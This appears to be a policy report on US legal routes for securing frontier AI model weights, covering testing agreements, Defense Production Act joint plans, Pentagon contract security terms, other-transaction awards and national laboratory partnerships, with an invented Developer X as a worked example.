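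A longer renewal depends on the annual defense bill. Only the House version extends the act for ten years, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with limits on the government's cyber agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The administration wants a simple extension, as do 35 business groups, which argued in a letter that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack.

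If the act lapsed, it would still protect earlier actions, including the sharing companies had already done. But lawyers would be slower to approve new sharing, and that delay could matter a great deal during an attack.

### Testing and advice by agreement

A developer can also invite government red teams to test its defenses with tools and intelligence that private testers lack, as Gekker and colleagues recommend. The NSA already gives defense contractors some free protection, such as scans of their internet-facing systems, so even a small Pentagon contract can give a developer access to the NSA's help.

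The agreement has to settle three things in writing:

- **Consent.** Entering a computer without authorization is a federal crime, so the testers need permission that names the systems, dates and methods. If the developer rents servers, the cloud provider has to agree too.
- **Flaws.** The NSA also collects software flaws to use against foreign targets, and government policy lets agencies keep some of them secret. The developer should ask for a report on every flaw that the testers used.
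- **Use of findings.** The developer will want a promise that officials will not use a bad result to justify export controls. Officials may refuse to give one for a flaw that endangers the public.

The government pays its testers, who inspect only what the company permits, and the company pays for repairs. If the testers extract the model weights, the company receives a report of the failure but has no legal duty to fix anything. Either side can easily end the arrangement, and officials can expand it by testing more often. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) could add protection for the findings.

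### Joint plans under the Defense Production Act

Some security problems are hard for one developer to solve. Chipmakers may ignore a request for more secure chips from one customer but act on the same request from five. A developer may hesitate to adopt controls that slow its research if its rivals don't adopt them too. Competitors that privately agree on chip requests or controls risk an antitrust case.

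Section 4558 of title 50, a part of the DPA that does not expire with the rest, gives them a way to do it. The process has five steps:

1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. A foreign campaign to steal model weights should qualify.
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval to begin.
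3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the government chairs. Antitrust officials attend, and the agency announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. It can close a meeting that would reveal secrets.
4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive method would reasonably achieve its purpose, and publish that finding.
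5. The agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. Antitrust officials monitor it throughout.

To use the agreement as a defense in an antitrust suit, a company must prove that the agreement covered its conduct. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to break the antitrust laws. Companies could still face privacy and employment suits, so developers would need more legal protection before they could safely use an agreement to circulate a blacklist of suspect employees.

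Members pay for their own work under an agreement. Antitrust officials check for harm to competition, but nobody checks the members' security unless the agreement provides for it. A member that breaks the agreement loses its antitrust defense for that conduct. Members can also leave the agreement.

The government has used this power for shipping capacity in wartime and, since 2025, for nuclear fuel. During the pandemic, FEMA completed an agreement on medical supplies in August 2020, five months after the President declared an emergency. A five-month wait is too long to respond to a break-in but acceptable for a joint chip specification, which will take years to have an effect.

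### Security terms in government contracts

A contract is the first of these routes through which the government can penalize poor security. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the defense secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework covers physical security as well as cybersecurity, according to the statutory wording in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). The Pentagon must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on risks to the AI in the Pentagon's own systems, such as poisoned training data and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence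 Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Once the framework is ready, the Pentagon has to put it into its procurement rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its program for checking contractors' security. The framework would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. CMMC's second level is based on NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard that RAND also includes in SL3, so a developer preparing for one does much of the work for the other.

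The contractor pays for compliance, though some contracts let it recover part of the cost. Depending on the level, the contractor assesses itself, hires an accredited private assessor or undergoes a government assessment. A contractor that fails the assessment cannot win the contract, and one that knowingly lies about its security can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

The framework could still miss the least secure copies of a model's weights. Developers often run the same weights for military and commercial customers, and RAND points out that one less secure copy can undo the protection of all the others, so a clause that covers only the Pentagon's copy would achieve little. Covering every copy would affect most of a developer's business, and a developer with little defense revenue might give up the contract rather than comply. CMMC also exempts contracts that are only for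 off-the-shelf products, and developers will probably argue that a standard model qualifies.

### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Congress may add to these duties. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary issue voluntary guidance and set reporting requirements for large AI contractors whose models the Pentagon already uses (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill lists a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It also lists a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which could leave less time for security checks.

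Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a broader antitrust exemption as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The text is in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13. It would let companies share information about AI security risks and help each other address them, including the theft of weights and attempts to copy a model by querying it systematically. Companies could also agree to delay training or release after giving the Attorney General written notice of the risk and the scope of the delay.

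Companies could act much faster under the amendment than under the DPA process because they would not have to wait for approval. The amendment would also put more trust in them. For example, two large developers could agree to hold back a type of model that a smaller rival needed, and the Attorney General would have to go to court to stop them. The draft limits this danger by requiring companies to prove good faith and a purpose that is almost entirely about security. A short waiting period after the notice would be a sensible addition.

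### Taking Developer X from SL2 to SL3

Suppose a fictional company, Developer X, is at SL2 in February. That month it gives its unreleased model to most of its engineers, and 600 people can read the weights directly. SL3 is the right next step because RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks at SL2. The figures below are invented, except for the one-year total, which follows the estimate by Gekker and colleagues.

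| Months | Step | Legal route | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Find every copy of the weights and delete strays | None needed | X |
| 2–4 | Move 560 people to a restricted interface; require two people to approve the other 40's direct access | Employment law review, so that X chooses the 40 by role and not nationality | X |
| 3–6 | Start an insider threat program and attend government briefings | Clearances for the briefings; the 2015 act for X's reports of attacks | X for staff, the government for briefings |
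| 4–9 | Meet NIST SP 800-171 | A contract clause, if X sells to the Pentagon | X |
| 8–11 | Undergo a private red team, then a government one | Contract, then testing agreement | X for the first, the government for the second |
| 12 | Repair and retest | Same agreement | X |

X would finish the following January, four months after its planned September release to trusted partners. It could still release on time if it kept the weights on its own servers and let partners use the model only over the internet. X should wait to install the model on partners' machines, because its new controls would not protect a copy there.

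The cut from 600 people to 40 does the most good for the least money, and X can make it without the government's help. Government help matters most for the second red team, which can show X how a foreign intelligence service would get in. If that team gets in, the testing agreement alone does not oblige X to delay the release. Officials who want that obligation would have to write it into a contract.

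X can later relax the measures separately. It could end the government tests if the threat eased, but it would have little reason to give 560 people direct access again.

### Slower research, large firms and late standards

Developers object that security slows research, and RAND's experts found the measures that hurt productivity and collaboration the most controversial. As a rough calculation, suppose theft would wipe out the 90-day lead over Chinese models mentioned earlier. A developer whose research slowed by 10 percent because of new controls would lose about 36 days a year, so the controls would be worth it only if they cut the yearly risk of theft by at least 40 percentage points. Controls that slowed research by 2 percent would need to cut the risk by only about 8 points. The calculation leaves out the damage that thieves could do with a dangerous model, which would justify more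 security.

This favors SL3 for nearly every frontier developer now. SL4 and SL5 make sense for a few models whose theft would be a disaster, while the rest of the company works under lighter rules.

Hardening also costs small firms proportionally more. If SL3 took 50 extra security engineers at $400,000 each, the $20 million bill would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earned $10 billion and 20 percent for one that earned $100 million. Large developers also help write the standards, and security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The government could reduce the disadvantage by sharing smaller developers' costs or opening secure facilities at the national laboratories to them. Exempting small firms would be worse, since spies would target the company with the weakest defenses.

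The opposite objection is that voluntary standards arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 matters most for a developer close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If SL5 takes until 2031, it will come years after the models that need it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5 sooner.

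A legal requirement would not close the gap by itself. A law mandating SL5 today would require equipment that does not exist, and the Pentagon's contract rules show that mandates have their own delays. Early on, the government can help most by paying for the parts that take longest, such as prototypes of secure chips and a first enclave that several developers could share.

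## Paying for prototypes through other transactions

The Pentagon normally uses an other transaction (OT) to pay for a prototype, such as a secure chip, without following its usual purchasing rules. In 2025 it signed OTs with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million. It can use an OT to pay a developer to give testers access to a model, improve the model's security and deploy it for military users. But the law sets few of the terms, so the result depends heavily on what the two sides write into the agreement.

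### What an OT leaves out

Congress defined OTs mainly by what they are not. Unlike a CRADA, an OT lets the partner receive federal money. Procurement contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a long rulebook with standard clauses on costs, audits, intellectual property and termination, but OT negotiators start with a "blank sheet of paper", in the words of *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

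A company can avoid some federal contracting requirements through an other transaction. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on OpenAI's agreement in a commercial database of federal awards, lists the company as a large business but as exempt from federal cost accounting standards and from filing a subcontracting plan.

The exemption can also remove protections that officials want. The Pentagon's new security framework for AI will apply to contractors through procurement rules. Those rules do not automatically cover OTs, so officials would have to write the framework's security terms into each agreement. Export controls and fraud laws still apply, and the prototype statute keeps the ethics rules for federal purchasing in place.

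### Research, prototypes and civilian agencies

Congress first gave the power to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1989, for research, and later extended it to the whole Pentagon. Research OTs, under 10 U.S.C. 4021, pay for basic, applied or advanced research, often on technology with both commercial and military uses. The partner should match the government's money where practicable. The statute also exempts some confidential company submissions from public-records requests for five years, according to the copy on GovInfo. A CRADA, by contrast, can protect what the two sides produce together as well.

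Prototype OTs, under 10 U.S.C. 4022, are far more common. GAO found that they accounted for $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed through prototype and production OTs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines a prototype broadly, to include a business process, a demonstration that something is useful in operations, and a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", which describes most military uses of a commercial AI model.

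The project must still be directly relevant to making Pentagon staff more effective or to improving systems the department uses or plans to acquire. Testing whether a model is safe to run on a military network would qualify. Testing whether the public version could help a terrorist fits poorly, and CAISI's agreements suit it better.

Some civilian agencies have similar powers. NASA has made agreements of this kind since 1958. The Energy Department relies on 42 U.S.C. 7256, and in March 2026 it published model agreements for the Genesis Mission, its program to speed up science with AI. Homeland Security's power may have lapsed. A 2022 amendment extended it only to September 30, 2024, according to the text on CustomsMobile, so the department's cyber agency would have to find a later extension before signing such an agreement.

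### From solicitation to production

The Pentagon must choose partners competitively as far as practicable, but it can design its own competition. Space Force officials told GAO that they cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection by using oral presentations and a simpler process. The Pentagon can also work through a consortium, a standing group of companies and universities whose manager passes on the Pentagon's requests and money. Consortia received about half of prototype OT money in those four years.

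An agreement must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT.

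A company of almost any size generally counts as nontraditional if it has not done defense work under the Pentagon's full cost accounting rules in the past year. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, and HigherGov shows OpenAI qualifying in the same way, with no outside money reported. A frontier developer will therefore rarely need to share the cost.

Approval depends on the expected cost to the Pentagon, including all options. The thresholds in the table were still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*.

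| Expected cost | Who approves | What the approver must find |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype up to $100 million | The official with authority to sign | One of the four conditions is met |
| Prototype from $100 million to $500 million | Head of the contracting office, or the director of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit or the Missile Defense Agency | Also, that an OT is essential to the project's success |
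| Prototype above $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive, or one of the same directors | Also, that an OT is essential to critical national security objectives; Congress's defense committees get 30 days' notice |
| Follow-on production above $100 million | A senior acquisition official | The prototype met the rules and an OT is essential to critical national security objectives; the committees get notice |

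Congress may change the authority again. The House Armed Services Committee chairman's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill lists an amendment to it.

The two sides then negotiate ownership. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) offer two versions of the patent terms and two of the data terms. They define an "AI artifact" broadly enough to include weights, prompts, outputs and test suites, and they require the company to promise that none of its artifacts infringes anyone else's rights. That promise is hard to make for a developer that trained its model on a large share of the public web, so the developer should ask to narrow it. The developer should also record before work starts that it built the original weights at its own expense. The parties also need to agree on who owns weights that they train further during the project.

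Neither statute specifies what the government may do with a model once it has one, so the parties must also negotiate any limits on use. These limits matter for recruitment as well as principle, as Google found in 2018 over Project Maven, a military program that used its AI to analyze drone video. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), Google employees asked the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology".

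Payment usually follows milestones. Under the Energy Department's model, the company delivers a result and the department has ten business days to accept or reject it. If the department rejects the result, it must describe the specific fault and give the company a chance to repair it. Once the result is accepted, the company can request payment, and the department pays within 30 days of the request. The department funds the next milestone only if it has approved the last one and has the money. It can end the agreement if the company misses a deadline.

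The Pentagon can then award production to the same partners without another competition, provided it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype. It can make this award through another OT or an ordinary contract. On June 16, 2025, for example, the Navy gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks on its ships under this exception. Officials on two programs told GAO that skipping the second competition was the main benefit of the power to make these follow-on awards.

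### The $200 million awards

The award to OpenAI appeared on the same day, in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). Awards to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, an xAI affiliate, followed in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The four nearly identical notices each describe a fixed-amount prototype OT worth $200,000,000, under which the company would develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and office work by July 2026. Each also records that the Pentagon was obligating $1,999,998.

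The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the government could pay under the agreement. The obligation, the amount it legally committed to pay, was one percent of that. Across the four companies, the Pentagon committed about $8 million at signing against headline values of $800 million. It owed nothing more unless it chose to order more work and had money from Congress to pay for it.

The companies' announcements tended to stress the larger figure, the contract ceiling. Kelly (2025) announced Google's award under the headline *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, although the text calls the sum a ceiling. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement with a $200 million ceiling. When OpenAI's award came out, Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the Pentagon had obligated little of the money and that the schedule was short for a contract with such a large headline value.

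Later records show almost no growth in these commitments. By March 2026 the Pentagon had raised its commitment under OpenAI's $200 million agreement by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and extended the agreement by a year to June 2027. HigherGov still listed $1,999,998 for Google in October 2025. That month US Cyber Command signed a separate one-year OT with OpenAI for training on its AI platform, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Cyber Command committed the full $3.5 million at once, more than the Pentagon had committed under the $200 million agreement.

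The official announcements do not list what the companies delivered. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the awards, and its *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) said the aim was to develop agentic workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps toward a goal. It named no particular product or test. The extension of OpenAI's agreement could mean that the prototype was late, or that officials wanted to keep a convenient agreement open.

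A high ceiling still lets officials expand a successful project quickly without starting again, and a company may put better staff on work that could grow. But the sum obligated is a better measure of how much influence the Pentagon has bought. The original production OT for the Army's headset program with Microsoft was worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. After technical trouble and a cut in the program's scale, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

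### The classified-network agreements of 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. The networks are rated Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive work. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* says the companies will provide resources to deploy the AI for "lawful operational use". It gives no prices and does not say whether the agreements are other transactions.

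DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was missing from the list after its dispute with the department over limits on military use. The department said it wanted many suppliers so that it would not depend on one. With eight companies on the list, it can also do without a supplier that insists on its own terms.

OpenAI had published some of its terms in February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud and with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates. The company does not supply versions without safeguards or put its models on devices in the field. It can therefore check whether the military is respecting the company's limits, which is stronger protection than a written promise. The protection weakens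 if OpenAI's staff lack the clearances to see what the software has flagged.

Testing also needs its own clause, because CAISI's testers want a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and a deployment agreement like OpenAI's rules that out.

### One agreement, three modes

Milestones let officials put monitoring, security hardening and acceleration into one OT and pay for each step only after the previous one has worked. Suppose Developer X gives its new model to its own engineers in February and signs a prototype OT with the Pentagon in March. The developer, dates and prices in this example are invented.

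| Due | Mode | What X does | What triggers payment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Monitoring | Gives testers eight weeks with a reduced-safeguard version on X's machines | Testers confirm they had the agreed access | $3 million |
| August | Monitoring | Repairs the flaws and allows a retest | Testers finish the retest | $2 million |
| January | Security hardening | Reaches SL3 | A government red team fails to copy the weights | $10 million |
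| April | Acceleration | Installs the model on a classified network | The network's security officials authorize it | $20 million |
| The following April | Acceleration | Serves 20,000 military users for a year | X supplies the service each month | $48 million |

The service price assumes $200 per user per month. The ceiling is $83 million, which keeps the agreement below the first approval threshold. At signing, the Pentagon would obligate only the $5 million for testing. If it stopped after the security milestone, it would have spent $15 million, or 18 percent of the ceiling.

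The first payment is for access, because paying for a good score would give X a reason to hide its model's dangerous skills. The security payment has to depend on a result, so the government should choose the red team. The testers should decide whether X has met the first three milestones, because the office that wants to deploy the model has 20,000 users waiting and will be tempted to accept a weak repair. The agreement could allow a senior official to waive a milestone, but only in writing and with a copy to Congress.

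Two parts of this plan fit the statute poorly. X's own security counts as part of a prototype only if the Pentagon plans to acquire the model, so a security project that doesn't lead to military deployment would need another legal basis. CAISI also cannot sign a Pentagon OT, but its testers could take part under an arrangement between the two departments, or X could keep the testing in a CRADA and use the OT for everything else.

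X's 1,000 foreign nationals could help with the testing and security work, subject to any required export licenses. The classified installation would need some of the 60 employees whose clearances were due in October, and a delay in those clearances would hold up the largest payments.

A successful pilot could lead to a much larger follow-on deal. Serving 200,000 people at $100 a month each would cost $240 million a year, so a senior acquisition official would have to approve the deal and notify Congress. X may have replaced the model by then, and a competitor could argue that the new model isn't the prototype X completed. The parties should therefore define the prototype as a service that runs X's current model, and require a fresh test whenever X changes the model, so that a test of one model can't justify years of spending on its successors.

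The government can easily wind down the agreement by declining to fund the next milestone. Keeping the security gains is harder, because X has no duty to stay at SL3 after the last payment. The agreement should require X to stay at SL3 for as long as it holds government data or the government runs X's model. Even then, the money gives the government limited influence. If X earned $2 billion a year, an $83 million agreement over about two years would bring in roughly 2 percent of its revenue.

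### Why companies like them, and what auditors found

Bowne's law thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), makes the fullest case for other transactions (OTs). Bowne surveyed business leaders at AI firms of different sizes and interviewed some of them. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but found its contract rules and purchasing practices a serious obstacle. They wanted agreements that the Pentagon awards quickly and that the parties can negotiate and revise as the work proceeds. Bowne argues that such agreements suit AI development, which proceeds by repeated trial and adjustment, while a standard contract tends to fix the requirements at the start. He recommends training more officials to write OTs and asking Congress to widen the authority.

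The study explains why firms sign, but not whether the military gets working products. Companies would probably favor lighter rules whether or not the products worked. Bowne also finished the study in February 2023, before frontier developers had become major defense suppliers. The largest of them can now afford the lawyers that a standard contract requires.

GAO's audit found that the Pentagon could not show the results of its OT spending. Annual commitments through OTs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The department does not know how many prototypes led to production because it has no reliable way to track those that moved to standard contracts. The department's report to Congress for fiscal 2023 listed 48 such contracts, but only seven were standard production contracts. About 94 percent of OT money went to agreements said to involve significant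 participation by nontraditional firms, but the department could not say how much those firms received.

GAO also examined 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OTs. Ten planned to switch to standard contracts before production, partly because those contracts give officials a better view of costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. The sample does not represent all OTs, and satellites and missiles are different from software. But the officials' concern about costs applies at least as strongly to AI, since outsiders have little idea what it costs a developer to serve a model.

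Signing an OT quickly does not guarantee that the project will finish on time. In 2018 the Pentagon awarded a prototype OT for a computer system to support background investigations for security clearances, with full deployment planned for 2019. The system was still delayed when the department awarded a production OT in 2021, and officials had obligated $324 million by April 2025. Officials told GAO that a well-written OT cannot make up for a badly planned purchase.

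The administration nevertheless made OTs the default for much military software in March 2025, and in April Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer them more generally. By December, GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in OT use. The advantage of OTs over standard contracts may also be shrinking, because the fiscal 2026 defense act exempted nontraditional contractors from several ordinary requirements, according to GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

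### Outside scrutiny and losing bidders

GAO can usually examine a company's records under a prototype OT that provides for more than $5 million in payments, for up to three years after the last payment. This right does not cover a company that had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, as could be the case for a developer on its first federal deal. The contracting office can also waive it after notifying Congress. The Pentagon seldom publishes the agreements themselves, so outsiders often see only the title, the maximum value and the amount obligated.

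Competitors also have less ability to challenge an OT. A company that loses a competition for a standard contract can protest to GAO, and a timely protest usually pauses the work for up to 100 days. For an OT, GAO generally reviews only whether the agency had the authority to use one. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears contract protests, have disagreed about when they can review OTs.

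A protest can still succeed. In 2018 Oracle challenged a production OT, originally capped at $950 million, that the Pentagon had awarded to REAN Cloud. GAO upheld the protest because the prototype agreement had not provided for production and REAN had not finished the prototype. Congress has since made it much harder to object that the agreement did not provide for production, by allowing a follow-on award even if the original request for proposals never mentioned one.

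Public records list the 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as competed, so if either company completes its prototype, the Pentagon could move it straight into production. A rival with a better model by then might have no chance to bid. Officials could reduce the problem by giving follow-on awards short terms. They could also publish each agreement's milestones and payments, except for classified details, so that Congress could see whether a company had earned its next award.

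### When a later administration wants different terms

Developers can negotiate limits on the use of their models, but officials can use the same flexibility to ask for those limits to be removed. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed its offices to seek "any lawful use" terms for AI, and its dispute with Anthropic followed. A developer that had negotiated limits in 2025 had no guarantee that they would last beyond the next negotiation.

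Officials usually can't change an OT alone. Under the Energy Department's model agreement, both sides must sign any significant change. But either side can leave without cause on 30 days' notice, and the government then decides how much of the current milestone to pay for. The company can't recover the profit it expected from later milestones. If it disputes the decision, its final appeal under the agreement is to another official in the same department. The government therefore risks little by threatening to leave, while the company's potential loss depends on how much it has spent in expectation of later payments.

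Developer X could weaken such a threat by asking for 90 days' notice instead of 30, payment of its costs for work already under way, and a rule that its use limits continue to apply to any copy the government keeps. It should also avoid building a classified data center on the basis of an unfunded ceiling. The Pentagon has good reason to want these terms too, since a company can leave just as easily, and a unit that relies on the model would need more than 30 days to replace it.

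## Working through a federally funded research center

Under a prototype agreement, officials and the developer deal with each other directly. The developer may not want the agency that could restrict its model to hold the weights, and the agency may have nobody who can test them. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can act as an intermediary. A contractor runs it, so it can hire outside the civil service, but it works mainly for one agency over many years. In return for this long commitment, officials expect the center to recruit and keep experts, respond quickly and give independent advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026).

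### What the rules require

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs these centers. The Energy Department adopted a rewritten version in August 2025 through the Department of Energy's *Class Deviation Findings and Determination* (2025). The Pentagon followed on February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The rewrite renumbers the rules as 35.401 to 35.409 and simplifies the wording, but the law firm Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a line-by-line comparison, shows few substantive changes.

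An agency may set up a center only for a special, long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. This condition is the hardest to satisfy for AI, because private companies and nonprofits already test frontier models. An agency would have to build the center's mission around what those organizations lack, such as nuclear weapons knowledge or access to classified intelligence on how foreign hackers work.

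The agency, or sponsor, then signs a sponsoring agreement with the center. Under the rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, the agreement must state the center's purpose, who gets its assets if the relationship ends, what happens to any money it has saved, and whether it may work for anyone else. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. At Energy Department laboratories, the operating contract also serves as the sponsoring agreement, according to CustomsMobile's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*.

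The center gets more access than an ordinary contractor, including access to sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary data. In return it must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (business ties that could bias its advice) and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. Unless the sponsor agrees to limits, this disclosure duty probably lets it see whatever a developer tells the center.

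A center may not compete with private firms for federal contracts, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. Its parent organization may still compete through its other businesses. The Pentagon's version of this rule lets three centers that work mainly as research laboratories respond to solicitations for technology programs. The Pentagon also cannot fund a center if one of the center's directors sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the center has a conflict policy that the department has approved. A developer with a Pentagon contract would therefore have trouble placing an executive who sits on its own board on the center's board.

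Before each renewal, the sponsor has to review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and cost-effective. The head of the agency makes the final decision. If the sponsor leaves and no other agency takes over, the center has to close.

### Which laboratories are FFRDCs

People often confuse the terms "national laboratory" and "FFRDC." An FFRDC has a particular kind of relationship with an agency, whoever owns its buildings. At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff. Most Energy Department laboratories fit both descriptions. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) is the official roster.

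| Institution | Who runs it | Examples | FFRDC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratory | A contractor, on a government site | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia, Oak Ridge, Argonne and 11 others | Yes |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Federal employees | The only one of the 17 national laboratories run this way | No |
| Nuclear weapons plant | A contractor, on a government site | Pantex, Y-12 | No |
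| Study or engineering center | A nonprofit or university | Centers run by RAND and MITRE; the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon | Yes |
| University-affiliated research center | A university | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Georgia Tech Research Institute | No |

The Pentagon gives university-affiliated centers long-term contracts without competition so that each maintains some essential engineering skill. These centers usually have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for other work, and many train students. They would be good places to develop testing methods but less suitable for testing secret models, since a university may have research deals with several of the developers.

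### An existing center as evaluator

The quickest way to use an FFRDC is to assign a testing task to an existing one. Since 2014, CAISI's parent, NIST, has sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC run by the nonprofit MITRE. Testing a model's hacking skills would fit that center's mission, but testing the model's biology knowledge probably would not.

CAISI could also use another agency's center if the sponsoring agency permits the work and the work fits the center's purpose. CAISI would have to document why private industry cannot do the job, and usually write a finding under the Economy Act, which lets agencies buy services from one another. The paperwork might take weeks or a few months. Using the center would be easy to justify for classified nuclear questions and hard to justify for a general benchmark that a private evaluator already sells.

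The Energy Department's laboratories have done this kind of work with developers. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos began studying how well AI models could help people with tasks in a biology laboratory. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, to find out what its models know about those weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the two had built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. The NNSA's experts knew which questions were dangerous, and Anthropic could hardly have learned that legally any other way.

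The Center for Communications and Computing, a defense center run by the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, could check the cryptographic findings that the NSA has asked companies to keep quiet. It has employed mathematicians to work on code-breaking for decades, so the NSA would get an expert opinion without putting a developer's whole team under contract. The developer would still need written terms on who owns any improvement the center made.

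Confidentiality works differently at a center than at an agency. The criminal law that bars federal employees from leaking trade secrets does not clearly cover a contractor's staff, so a developer needs nondisclosure agreements that it can enforce itself. Because a center is not an agency, public-records requests usually cannot reach papers that stay in its files, but a report that the center sends to CAISI becomes a government record.

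A pending Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would have NIST and the Energy Department run a joint testbed. This would put the laboratories' testing on a more regular basis than one-off tasks do.

### A national laboratory as secure host

A laboratory can also host testing. The weapons laboratories have guards, cleared staff and computer networks cut off from the internet, which a developer would need years to put in place. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer shared with scientists from Livermore and Sandia. The laboratories wanted the model for their own research, but the same setup would let cleared testers ask a model classified questions.

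Training a frontier model at the laboratories is much less practical. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026) put the Energy Department's supercomputers at more than 4 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second in total, using about 230 megawatts. At that speed, a run at Biden's former reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would take about seven hours, and one 100 times larger about 29 days. A real run would be far slower because the machines are at different laboratories, scientists need them for other work, and training uses only part of a computer's peak speed. Some of the total also probably comes from unfinished machines. Developers, meanwhile, are building single sites that draw a gigawatt or more.

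Companies have helped pay for the newest machines. The Department of Energy (2026) lists Lux as a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Oracle's cloud business and Nvidia. In such deals, the laboratory provides the site and power, the companies provide equipment, and both share the computing time. A developer could make a similar deal for a secure testing cluster, and the government would not have to buy the chips.

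The host arrangement is most likely to cause problems with ownership and staff. The government normally has broad rights to data that a laboratory produces under its operating contract, so a developer should bring in its model under a separate agreement, such as a CRADA, under which the weights and any retrained copy remain its property. Foreign nationals work at the laboratories, and showing them a controlled model's technical details could require an export license.

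### The Genesis Mission

The largest current program linking developers and laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade using AI. In December the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), so they do not by themselves commit anyone to spend money or hand over a model.

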